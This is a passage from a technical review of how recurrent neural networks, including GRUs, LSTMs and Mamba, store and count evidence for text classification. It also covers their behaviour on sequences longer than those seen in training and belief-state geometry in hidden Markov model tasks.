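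If a network confused neighboring totals, its accuracy figures could easily look normal, because the errors would mainly affect close calls. When phrases are drawn evenly from the possible two-class score vectors, as in the main experiments of Aitken and colleagues, 24% of ten-word phrases end in a tie or a lead of one word, but only 1.7% of 175-word phrases do. A network with this poor resolution would therefore still classify most long phrases correctly.

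A network could also divide its limited range unevenly, with wide gaps between small leads and narrow gaps between large ones. For example, it could store $\tanh(s/2.5)$ instead of the lead $s$. Leads of 0 and 1 would then be 0.38 apart, but leads of 9 and 10 would be only 0.0008 apart. This spacing makes small errors less likely to change the decision when a text ends with a small lead. But if an early lead of 10 later shrinks, the state has to pass back through the narrow gaps, where a tiny error corresponds to several words. In the three-class toy language, Aitken and colleagues found that an evidence word moved the state by roughly the same amount throughout a phrase, which suggests fairly even spacing at the lengths they used.

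Two other designs would avoid the problem. A network could store the count like an odometer, with several dials that turn at different rates, and two dials with 19 positions each would be enough for 351 leads. But a linear readout generally couldn't turn the dial positions into a decision. Ságodi and colleagues similarly note that memories based on oscillations may need a nonlinear readout. The LSTM is a simpler solution because the entries of its second vector have no fixed upper limit and can keep growing as evidence arrives. The part of its state that passes through tanh is still bounded, so the advantage depends on which part the readout uses.

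Aitken and colleagues found the same triangular geometry with toy phrases of varying length, so a network can learn it without knowing in advance when the phrase will end. But the triangle keeps its shape however tightly the totals are packed inside it, so the finding doesn't show that neighboring totals stay distinguishable as phrases get longer. Researchers could test this by training networks on phrases of up to $L$ words, with $L$ set to 10, 100 and 1,000, and measuring the distance between final states whose scores differ by one word. If that distance shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, the network is fitting the longer count into the same space. Phrases longer than any in training would be a separate and harder test.

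## What happens on sequences longer than those seen in training?

A network that classifies every ten-word phrase correctly may have learned to count, or it may have learned something that matches counting only up to ten words. The training loss can't distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on phrases in the training set, but testing the network on longer phrases can. How well it does on them depends partly on the task, since some tasks need the same small amount of memory at any length, while others need more as the phrase gets longer.

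### Parity and majority

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton can solve it. This machine has a fixed number of states, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and an answer for each state. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so a string of ten million symbols needs no more memory than a string of ten.

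Majority is the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. It is the two-class toy language without neutral words, with evid₂ as the 1 and evid₁ as the 0. No finite automaton solves it at every length. Suppose an automaton with $K$ states did. There are $K+1$ strings that contain from 0 to $K$ ones and no zeros, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ ones and $i < j$, must leave the automaton in the same state. If we add $i$ zeros to the end of both, it still ends in the same state for both and gives the same answer. But the first string is now a tie and the second has a majority of ones, so one of the answers is wrong.

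The strings in this proof have at most $2K-1$ symbols, so an automaton with six states must make a mistake by length 11. At any one length $L$, there are only $2L+1$ relative scores to distinguish, so the problem appears only when the length has no limit.

Strictly speaking, the proof applies to every network on a real computer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that a recurrent network whose hidden state has $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For a GRU with 128 units and 32-bit numbers, that is $2^{4096}$ states, more than the network could visit while reading any text. In practice, a network's ability to count depends on whether training finds an update function that uses these states to do so.

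In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained five-layer networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The averages below cover ten networks. The best results come from a separate set of 40 networks, validated on strings of up to 80 symbols.

| Network | Parity, average | Parity, best | Majority, average | Majority, best |
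|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 71% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| LSTM | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The averages are higher for majority, even though no finite automaton can solve that task. This is probably because small counting errors change the majority only when the counts are nearly equal, whereas missing a single 1 always reverses the parity.

Networks can also fail on long sequences even when the task requires few states. Thornton, Shey and Su (2026), in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, trained networks on strings of 5 to 20 digits to output the running sum modulo 10, which takes ten states. At ten times the maximum training length, GRUs averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the researchers' own design, which combines simple recurrent modules with a separate memory and a feedforward pathway, averaged 96.6%. At two million digits,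 the GRUs scored between 10% and 30%, where guessing gives 10%, while six of ten training runs of the researchers' design stayed at exactly 100%. Testing only at ten times the training length would not have revealed this difference. The researchers don't yet know how the successful networks store the sum.

### A network that solves parity at every length

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how a network learns a solution that works far beyond its training data. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to compute the parity of all 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten symbols. They used plain gradient descent on the squared error, with small initial weights and no regularization. The loss fell to zero on the training sequences and then on much longer ones, in tests up to length 10,000.

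To see what the network had learned, the researchers extracted an automaton from it after each pass through the data. Each sequence's final hidden state became a state of the automaton, and the network's update function determined the transitions. Two hidden states counted as one if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

At the start of training, the automaton had few states because small weights put all the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree in which every sequence had its own state, so the network was in effect memorizing the training set. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the error dropped at all the longer test lengths at once.

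Merging can extend the solution to every length. To see why, suppose every ten-symbol sequence ends in the same hidden state as some shorter sequence. Both then get the same output, and since the network fits the training data, both have the same parity. In any longer sequence, we can therefore replace the first ten symbols with the matching shorter sequence without changing the final hidden state or the parity. Repeating this step eventually produces a training sequence, which the network classifies correctly, so it classifies the original sequence correctly too. The argument requires the hidden states to coincide exactly, whereas the extraction only required them to be very close. The test at length 10,000 showed that the small remaining differences didn't build up.

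The final automaton had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe reduced it to the two-state solution with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging states that give the same outputs for every future input sequence.

### When two states merge

The loss doesn't require hidden states to merge, and two vectors of 100 numbers are unlikely to coincide by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give similar outputs. Suppose two sequences have the same target, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. If gradient descent moves the second sequence's hidden state toward the first's, the second output also moves toward the right answer, so merging the two states is sometimes the fastest way to lower the loss.

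They turned this into a model of two nearby hidden states that gradient descent can move freely. Every continuation of the two sequences in the training data has its own smooth output map, which the model replaces with a linear approximation. If the targets differ for any continuation, the two states end up apart. If the targets always agree, the squared distance between the states ends at $A$ when $A$ is positive and at zero otherwise, where

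$$A = d_0^2 - N\,\frac{\eta_h}{\eta_y}\,s_0$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial distance between the states, $N$ is the number of continuations, and $s_0$ measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a difference between the states. The effective learning rates $\eta_h$ and $\eta_y$ describe how quickly training moves the hidden states and the output maps. So states merge if they start close together, the outputs initially respond strongly to the difference between them, and training moves the hidden states quickly compared with the output maps.

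In an untrained network with small weights, each application of the update function shrinks the distance between two states by an average factor $G$, which is below 1. Longer sequences therefore start closer together, and longer continuations make the output less sensitive. Putting this into the formula gives a rough condition for merging:

$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every continuation } i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

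The targets after continuation $i$ are $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Two sequences can share a state only if they have the same target after every continuation. Even then, they share one only if the sequences are long enough, there is enough data and the initial weights are small enough.

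Longer sequences have fewer continuations in the training set, which works against merging. But each extra symbol only about halves $N$, while it increases $G^{n-m}$ at least tenfold, based on a rough calculation from the initial weights in the parity experiment that gives a $G$ of 0.1 or less.

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and in every pair the two sequences agreed on all possible future outputs. This is a less demanding test than it seems, because identical hidden states must produce identical outputs from then on. A network that fits its training data could hardly have merged a pair that disagreed. The theory's other predictions were stricter tests, and they held. Agreeing pairs began to merge only when the shorter sequence reached a certain length, although some pairs above that length stayed apart. These unmerged pairs explain the leftover states in the final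 automaton.

Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set perfectly, but accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% across a sharp boundary in these two settings. Networks with too little data or overly large initial weights kept the tree and performed at chance on longer sequences.

The theory also offers an explanation for the early tree. A hidden state that comes from a long sequence depends on more applications of the same weights, so it should change faster during training. When the states for a short and a long sequence move toward the same answer at different speeds, the distance between them can grow before it shrinks. Pairs with a large difference in length more often moved apart before merging. The average distance between states never fell during training, so merging was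 not a side effect of all the states drawing together.

Networks with tanh units gave similar results, as did other tasks based on randomly generated automata with up to seven states.

### What merging would do to a count

To count evidence, a network needs to merge some sequences. "Good, bad, neutral" and "neutral, bad, good" have the same score, so the correct answer is the same for both whenever the same words follow. If a network merges all such sequences, its hidden state depends only on the running score. The theory could therefore explain how a network learns to ignore word order in a language where order doesn't matter, though van Rossem and Saxe tested it only on tasks that a finite automaton can solve.

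The same process could also limit how high a network counts. Suppose a network learns majority from all strings of up to ten symbols. After six 1s, at most four symbols can follow, so 1s are certain to be the majority, and the same is true after seven 1s. Both strings have the same label after every continuation in the training data, so the condition allows them to merge. But on strings longer than those in training, their labels can differ. Six further 0s produce a tie in the first case and a majority of 1s in the second, so a network that had merged them would get one of these wrong. Parity doesn't have this problem, because two strings with the same label after every short continuation also have the same label after every longer one.

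Nobody appears to have looked for this kind of merging in a trained counter. The GRUs studied by Aitken and colleagues show no obvious sign of it, since an evidence word moved the state by about the same amount throughout a phrase. Those networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the lead in the logits grows. This may help keep large leads distinct.

### Why an LSTM can count further than a GRU

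A network that keeps all leads distinct also needs somewhere to put them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that the LSTM and the GRU differ in this respect, although people often treat them as interchangeable. The LSTM's second vector, the cell state, follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{c}_t$$

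The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the cell's old value to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, which lies between −1 and 1, to add. When both gates are 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, the cell's value goes up or down by exactly one. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the value does not change, which is the correct behavior for a neutral word.

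The GRU's single gate $g$ controls both how much of the old total is kept and how much new evidence is added, so a GRU can add new evidence only by shrinking the old total. The table compares an LSTM cell with a GRU unit whose gate is fixed at 0.9 and whose candidate value is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".

| Word | LSTM cell | GRU unit |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.100 |
| good | 2 | 0.190 |
| good | 3 | 0.271 |
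| bad | 2 | 0.144 |
| bad | 1 | 0.030 |
| bad | 0 | −0.073 |

The evidence is balanced, but the GRU unit ends on the negative side because, when the total is high, a "bad" subtracts more than a "good" adds. A GRU can compensate by making the candidate depend on the old state, and a trained GRU with a line attractor must do something like this. But Weiss and colleagues note that this requires the gates and the candidate to take precise intermediate values, which are hard to find and maintain. The compensation also works only over a limited range, because a GRU's state is bounded.

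The LSTM's settings are all at the extremes, where precision matters less. A gate is a sigmoid function of an input $a$, and for large $a$ the cell's time constant is about $e^a$ tokens. An input of 5 gives about 149 tokens and an input of 10 gives about 22,000. The weights only have to be large enough, whereas a line attractor in a vanilla RNN requires them to have an exact value.

Rounding still sets a limit in practice. A 32-bit cell that counts in steps of 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216.

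An LSTM may store a count that its readout cannot recover, because the readout usually receives the cell state only after it has passed through tanh. Tanh preserves the sign of a lead, which is enough for two classes, but not the difference between two large counts, since 20 and 21 both become 1 at 32-bit precision. For three classes, a network could store leads instead of separate counts, using one cell each for the lead of class 1 over class 2, class 1 over class 3, and class 2 over class 3. The class with the most evidence is ahead in both of its comparisons, so a linear readout that adds up the results picks it at any length. This construction shows that an LSTM can solve the toy language, though trained LSTMs may solve it differently.

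*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) makes the comparison more exact for saturated networks, the limit in which ever larger weights push all gates to 0 or 1. On inputs of length $n$, the memory of a saturated LSTM grows in proportion to $\log n$, while that of a GRU or a vanilla RNN stays constant. Counting requires this logarithmic growth, because storing a number up to $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves a matching upper bound, so LSTMs in this limit can do little more than run a few counters. The simple counters that Weiss and colleagues analyzed can't recognize palindromes, for example, because that requires remembering the order of the symbols.

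Weiss and colleagues found that recurrent networks with ReLU units can also count without bound. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) seems to conflict with this, since it proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata. The two papers probably mean different things by "finite precision". If the total number of bits is fixed, every counter, including the LSTM's, eventually reaches the largest value it can store.

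### Trained counters are slightly off

A recurrent network whose architecture allows it to count may not learn to count exactly. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognize strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. One of the LSTM's units visibly acted as a counter, and the network was correct up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it rejected balanced strings and accepted strings with one extra b. The GRU began accepting strings with an extra b at $n = 39$, well within its training range.

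The LSTM miscounted because its gates were close to 1 but not exactly 1. If each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* subtracts 0.98, the count is off by one after 100 pairs.

Matching brackets is a similar task, in which the network counts up for an opening bracket and down for a closing one. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported perfect accuracy with a single LSTM unit. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, used the same set-up but tested on much longer sequences. They trained ten single-unit networks of each type on sequences of up to 50 brackets, except for ReLU, where they trained 30 and kept the best ten.

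| Network | Sequences of 52–100 brackets correct | Average position of the first error in sequences of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

Only one of the 30 networks, a ReLU network, got any of the 1,000-bracket sequences entirely right, and it got 4% of them. ReLU networks are harder to train, but they can count exactly without saturated gates, so training can occasionally find good weights.

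On a sequence of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, which means they counted down slightly faster than they had counted up. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, as the worked example would suggest, because a GRU's downward steps are too large when the total is high. El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found saturated gates in the LSTMs, even after longer training.

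Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether the training objective causes these failures. They built a three-unit LSTM by hand that handled the a-and-b strings correctly for every $n$ they tested, up to 1,500. Their best trained LSTM first failed at $n = 73$, just beyond the longest validation string ($n = 71$). They measured the loss around the hand-built network and found that it was not at a minimum, so standard training would move away from this solution even if it started there. The usual penalties on weight size didn't help, which makes sense if an exact counter needs large weights to saturate its gates.

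The hand-built network did become an optimum when Lan and colleagues replaced those penalties with the number of bits needed to write down the weights. By this measure, 1 is simpler than 0.9873, although it is larger. But the measure changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize it.

Evidence classification tolerates more counting error than either of these tasks, because the network only has to track which class has more evidence, whereas recognizing a balanced string requires the counter to return to exactly zero.

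### States that never came up in training

When the parity network reads 10,000 symbols, it revisits states that it reached within the first ten. A counter can't do this because a lead of 15 requires a state that no ten-word phrase can produce, and training doesn't determine how the network behaves in that state.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes a general explanation along these lines, the unexplored states hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a recurrent model performs poorly on long inputs because it has overfitted to the hidden states that occurred in training, and long inputs produce states unlike them. The paper studies language models of four recent recurrent designs: Mamba-1, Mamba-2, gated linear attention (GLA) and RWKV-v6. These models predict the next token at every position and are usually scored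 by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

Several findings support the hypothesis. Perplexity rose sharply beyond the training length when that length was short, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid this. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters developed the problem only late in training, as expected if the cause is overfitting. In another Mamba-2 model, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the hidden state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

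The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's starting state during training. These models normally begin each sequence with a hidden state of zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu took published Mamba-2 models and trained them for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with other starting states. They then tested the models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, starting from zeros.

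| Starting state during the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state from an unrelated sequence ("state passing") | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |
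| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |

Results improved as the starting states became more like those the model produces. Noise with the right mean and variance still lacks the dependencies between entries of a real hidden state, which may be why it failed in the largest model. State passing worked as well as continuing the same text, so the model didn't have to read long documents in order. With 500 extra steps, the range reached 128,000 tokens. State passing also worked for the other three designs.

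Large hidden-state values alone were not the problem. After state passing, one model's values were larger than before at almost every position, but their spread no longer changed much beyond the training length.

A model could achieve low perplexity on long texts by using only recent tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested whether models could find a number hidden in a long passage. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token passages with matched noise as the starting state, the 780-million-parameter model found the number every time in passages of 256,000 tokens. On a copying task with training strings of 50 to 100 tokens and test strings of 300, state passing raised accuracy only from 27% to 47%.

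Factors other than the starting state also affect how recurrent models perform on longer sequences. In *On the Importance of Gating* (2026), models that began training with stronger gating did better at looking up items in lists longer than the 512 pairs they had trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) lets recurrent models call external tools as they work, which in theory allows them to handle problems of any length if the training examples are suitable.

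None of these experiments involved a classifier that counts evidence, and state passing would have to be changed to work for one. In next-token prediction, the targets stay the same whatever the starting state, so starting from an unrelated text's state teaches the model not to let old material disturb its predictions. After state passing, early tokens had less influence on the Mamba models' predictions. But a classifier that counts evidence should give its first word as much weight as its last.

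The labels would therefore have to count the evidence already in the starting state. If they covered only the new words, the network would learn to erase the earlier total. For example, if a phrase starts from a state with a lead of four for class 1 and adds six words for class 2, its label should be class 2, because class 2 now leads by two. Six more words for class 1 should change the label back to class 1. Training on such examples would expose the network to larger leads than any single short phrase can produce.

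## Do newer recurrent models such as Mamba store class evidence in the same way?

The 2019 and 2020 studies examined vanilla RNNs, UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs. Many newer recurrent networks are state-space models, and the best known is Mamba, introduced in 2023. No published study appears to have repeated the earlier analyses on a Mamba model trained to classify text. The closest evidence comes from a proof about a small Mamba classifier, from probes of pretrained language models, and from tasks in which the hidden cause of the tokens changes over time.

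### A recurrence without a nonlinearity

A state-space layer updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

In Mamba, the current token determines both $A_t$, which sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $B_t$, which sets how the layer writes the token into the state. The layer only multiplies the old state by $A_t$, without passing it through a tanh. Nonlinear steps come before and after the recurrence, and a full model stacks many such layers.

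A state with a single number shows what different values do:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$
$$v(\text{good}) = 1, \quad v(\text{bad}) = -1, \quad v(\text{neutral}) = 0$$

| Kept share $a$ | good | good | bad | neutral | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Exact integrator |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | Leaky integrator |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Reset at every token |

The leaky version ends with a negative total even though "good" appeared twice and "bad" only once. In Mamba, the fraction of the state kept at each step depends on the token, so the same layer could keep its total when it reads "the" and discard it when it reads "overall".

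In Mamba, a step size $\Delta$ sets both how much of its old value each channel keeps and how much it writes. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the kept share as $e^{-a\Delta}$ and the amount written as proportional to $\Delta$, where $\Delta = \ln(1+e^{z})$. Here $a$ is a positive constant that the channel learns, and $z$ is a learned weighted sum of the token vector's entries. A token with a very negative $z$ has a step size near zero and leaves the state almost unchanged, as a neutral word should. An evidence token needs a larger step, so it also erases a little of the old total. With $a = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 1$, the channel writes the token and keeps 99.9% of the old total. Mamba can therefore approximate an exact integrator very closely.

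The share of a word's contribution that survives is $e^{-a\sum\Delta}$, where the sum runs over the step sizes of all later tokens. The contribution could last through a thousand neutral words with step sizes near zero, and then a few tokens with large steps could nearly erase it, so a single time constant measured in tokens would describe such a layer poorly.

For a given input token, the layer's recurrent Jacobian is exactly $A_t$, so the formula $g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, which Sun and Lu used as an approximation for GRUs and LSTMs, is exact here. But $A_t$ changes with each token, so the usual search for fixed points with zero input could mislead. In the formula above, a zero vector gives $z = 0$ and $\Delta = \ln 2$, so a channel with $a = 1$ loses half its state at each step. The search would find a single fixed point at zero, even if the layer held its total well through real neutral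 words. (Released Mamba models add a bias to $z$, which changes how much state is lost but doesn't remove the problem.) A search in Mamba should use the vectors of actual neutral words instead.

Negation may also work differently in Mamba. In the GRU trained on Yelp reviews, "not" shifted the hidden state, which changed what "good" added to it. In a single state-space layer, what "good" adds to the state doesn't depend on the previous state. But Mamba mixes each token with the few before it just before the recurrence, and lower layers supply further context, so "not good" could reach the recurrence as one piece of negative evidence. The layer that accumulates evidence might then not need separate directions for modifiers.

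### A classifier that counts while its state forgets

Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, proved that a simplified Mamba model can learn to classify by majority vote. Each token in their data is a noisy copy of one of several perpendicular patterns, one for each of the two classes and the rest fillers. With enough examples and training steps, gradient descent produces a model that classifies new sequences without error. The numbers of examples and steps needed both grow with the inverse square of the gap between the two classes' shares of the tokens.

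The model has one Mamba layer followed by a small feedforward network, and it averages the network's outputs over all positions. The Mamba layer has a gate $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. It keeps a share $1-\sigma$ of the old state and adds the new token with weight $\sigma$. During training, the gate's input grows for both class patterns and hardly changes for fillers. Shandirasegaran and colleagues describe this as selecting the relevant tokens.

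The equations suggest that fillers erode the stored evidence rather than leave it unchanged. Training starts with $\sigma = 0.5$ for every token. If fillers stay near that value, each one erases half the state, and evidence tokens, whose gates move toward 1, overwrite most of it. The state then holds little beyond the latest evidence.

The classifier instead counts evidence by averaging its outputs. Apart from a factor that depends on how the layer matches pairs of tokens, an evidence token followed by fillers contributes its full weight to the output at its own position, half to the next, a quarter to the one after, and so on. These contributions add up to about twice the full weight wherever the token appears, except near the end of the sequence. A classifier that averages its outputs can therefore count evidence even if it forgets each token within a few positions.

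In a second task, every sequence contained two tokens of each class pattern, and the label depended on which pair was closer together. Training made the gate's input strongly negative for filler tokens, so the hidden state persisted through them. So whether Mamba's hidden state preserves evidence through neutral words depends on the task and on where the readout takes its input. To compare Mamba with the networks of 2019 and 2020, a researcher would have to read the answer from only the final position.

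Training may also change Mamba's dynamics less than those of older networks. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared trained and untrained networks on a simple task. Most trained Mamba models still had dynamics similar to those of an untrained one, which suggests that learning happened mostly in the readout. RNNs did not show this pattern, possibly because Mamba's initial weights already make much of its state decay slowly, whereas a GRU has to learn a slow direction. If the same held for text classification, slow modes in a trained Mamba would be weak evidence that it had learned to integrate, and researchers would need to compare them with the modes of an untrained copy.

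### What a probe of the final state found

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested what a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba language model stores about a sentence. They froze the model, fed it sentences, and trained small classifiers on vectors taken from it. One vector came from the raw final state, and the others came from the layer's outputs, which are token-dependent weighted sums of the state, then passed through further learned steps.

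| Input to the small classifier | Sentiment accuracy (SST-2) | Grammaticality correlation (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw final state | 79.0% | 0.000 |
| Output at the end of each 32-token patch | 80.5% | 0.246 |
| Average of all outputs | 84.4% | 0.253 |

The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. It is scored by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the correct labels. With the raw final state, the classifier labeled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. A frozen RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, reached 0.475 with averaged outputs.

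Wagh and Singh attribute this to the final states of different sentences being nearly identical. The average cosine between them was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, so the classifier received almost the same input for every sentence. They hypothesize that the layer's slow decay and a shared projection push every sentence's state in the same direction.

The paper's own results make the constant-input explanation hard to accept. The same kind of state gave 79.0% on SST-2, where a constant input would give about 50%, although the 79.0% comes from a single training run. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, the patch outputs were even more alike than the raw final states (average cosine 0.9999 versus 0.9992), yet they still worked on CoLA.

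Two states can have a high cosine and still differ in the information a classifier needs. For example, the states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a readout that uses only the second number separates them perfectly. A large shared component can still make training hard, because the useful differences are tiny compared with the rest of the input. Wagh and Singh's classifier rescaled each vector but did not subtract the average over sentences. Subtracting that average, and then scaling each entry by how much it varies, would be a simple test of whether the failure comes from the state or from training the classifier.

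Wagh and Singh also averaged the 16 numbers that Mamba's raw state stores per channel into one, which can lose information. To illustrate with two numbers instead of 16, if one sentence leaves (3, −3) in a channel and another leaves (−3, 3), both pairs average to zero. The model's readout gives the numbers different weights, so it can distinguish the two sentences.

We could infer little about how Mamba stores class evidence when trained to classify, even from a clear failure on CoLA. Training arranges a classifier's final states to suit the readout, whereas a language model's state only has to help predict further text. Sentiment is useful for that prediction, as the sentiment neuron showed, but whether the sentence just finished was grammatical probably matters less. This would also fit the better result on SST-2. The model also has 24 layers and may keep different information in different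 layers.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) uses an auto-encoder to try to recover the input text from Mamba's hidden state, which tests how much of the input the state retains. The paper notes that earlier work had shown when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets. In a classifier, this method could help distinguish a state that stores only evidence totals from one that also keeps a record of the words.

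### Belief states when the cause can change

Evidence counting assumes that the class stays the same throughout the text. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the hidden cause of the tokens can change from one token to the next. An ideal observer then keeps a belief state, a list of probabilities, one for each possible current cause. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the update as

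$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each cause to each other cause while producing token $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

If the cause never changes, $T^{(x)}$ has entries only on its diagonal, and taking logarithms gives the sum of log-likelihoods used for fixed classes. If the cause can change, the observer should gradually forget old evidence, so a perfect line attractor, which retains it, would be a mistake. Suppose a text's mood switches between positive and negative with probability 0.1 before each word. Suppose also that "great" is four times as likely in a positive mood and "awful" is eight times as likely in a negative one. Starting from 0.5, one "great" raises the probability of a positive mood to 0.80, which falls to 0.74 after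 one neutral word and to 0.53 after ten. Word order also matters, since "great, awful" leaves a probability of 0.26 and "awful, great" leaves 0.48, whereas with a fixed cause both would give 0.33.

The belief update is closely related to Mamba's recurrence. The denominator only rescales the probabilities, so the observer can wait until the end to normalize. Without it, the update is $h_t = h_{t-1}T^{(x_t)}$, which only multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends on the current token.

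For fixed classes the matrix is diagonal, like Mamba's $A_t$, so a Mamba layer could in principle count evidence by shrinking its state. Suppose it has two channels, one per class, that both start at 1. "Great" multiplies the negative channel by 1/4 and leaves the positive one unchanged, while "awful" multiplies the positive channel by 1/8 and leaves the negative one unchanged. After three "great" and one "awful", the positive channel holds 1/8 and the negative one 1/64. This gives the correct odds of 8 to 1, and a linear readout can pick the right class by comparing the two values. Here a word's deflection shrinks as the channel's value does. In the GRUs that Aitken and colleagues studied, the deflection stayed roughly the same, so measuring deflections in a trained Mamba would show which method it uses.

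When the cause can change, the matrix also has to move probability from one cause to another. A Mamba layer multiplies each number in its state separately, so a single layer generally cannot do this. A model would need several layers or an approximation.

### Belief geometry in trained networks

Belief states over three causes fill part or all of a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one cause. This triangle resembles the one Aitken and colleagues found, but it stores probabilities instead of scores, so a word usually moves the state less when the state is near a corner. Similar triangular plots could therefore come from different codes. Fitting linear maps from the hidden state to the probabilities and to the scores would distinguish them.

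Shai and colleagues fitted such a map to a transformer and recovered the predicted beliefs, including their fractal pattern within the triangle. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the test to vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each trained to predict the next token of a single fixed process. In the LSTMs, the angles between the mapped states matched those between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. Untrained networks gave poor fits.

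*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that for Mess3, one of the three processes, belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot determine which of the two a network represents. Across 40 HMMs, the paper's probes of off-the-shelf language models found more information about beliefs than next-token predictions would supply, roughly to the extent that theory allowed.

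### Why the LSTM failed where Mamba succeeded

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) drew a new hidden Markov model (HMM) for every sequence, with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a header describing the HMM's probabilities, and the network had to update its belief as the symbols arrived. The error is the average difference, in bits, between the uncertainty of the network's prediction and that of the exact Bayesian answer.

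Two other tasks served as comparisons. In the elimination task, the network received a one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, one pair at a time, and had to rule out outputs already used. In the recall task, it had to retrieve the item paired with a given cue.

| Network | Elimination error (bits) | HMM error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
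| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

The LSTM matched Mamba at accumulating evidence about a fixed mapping, but on the HMM task it did no better than a feedforward network. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed cause but cannot carry a belief forward when the cause changes.

The LSTMs of Riechers and colleagues did this, however. They learned one process, so their weights could encode its probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM had to read new probabilities from the header and apply them to its belief at every step. It therefore more likely failed because it had difficulty following a rule given in the input than because it had difficulty storing a changing belief.

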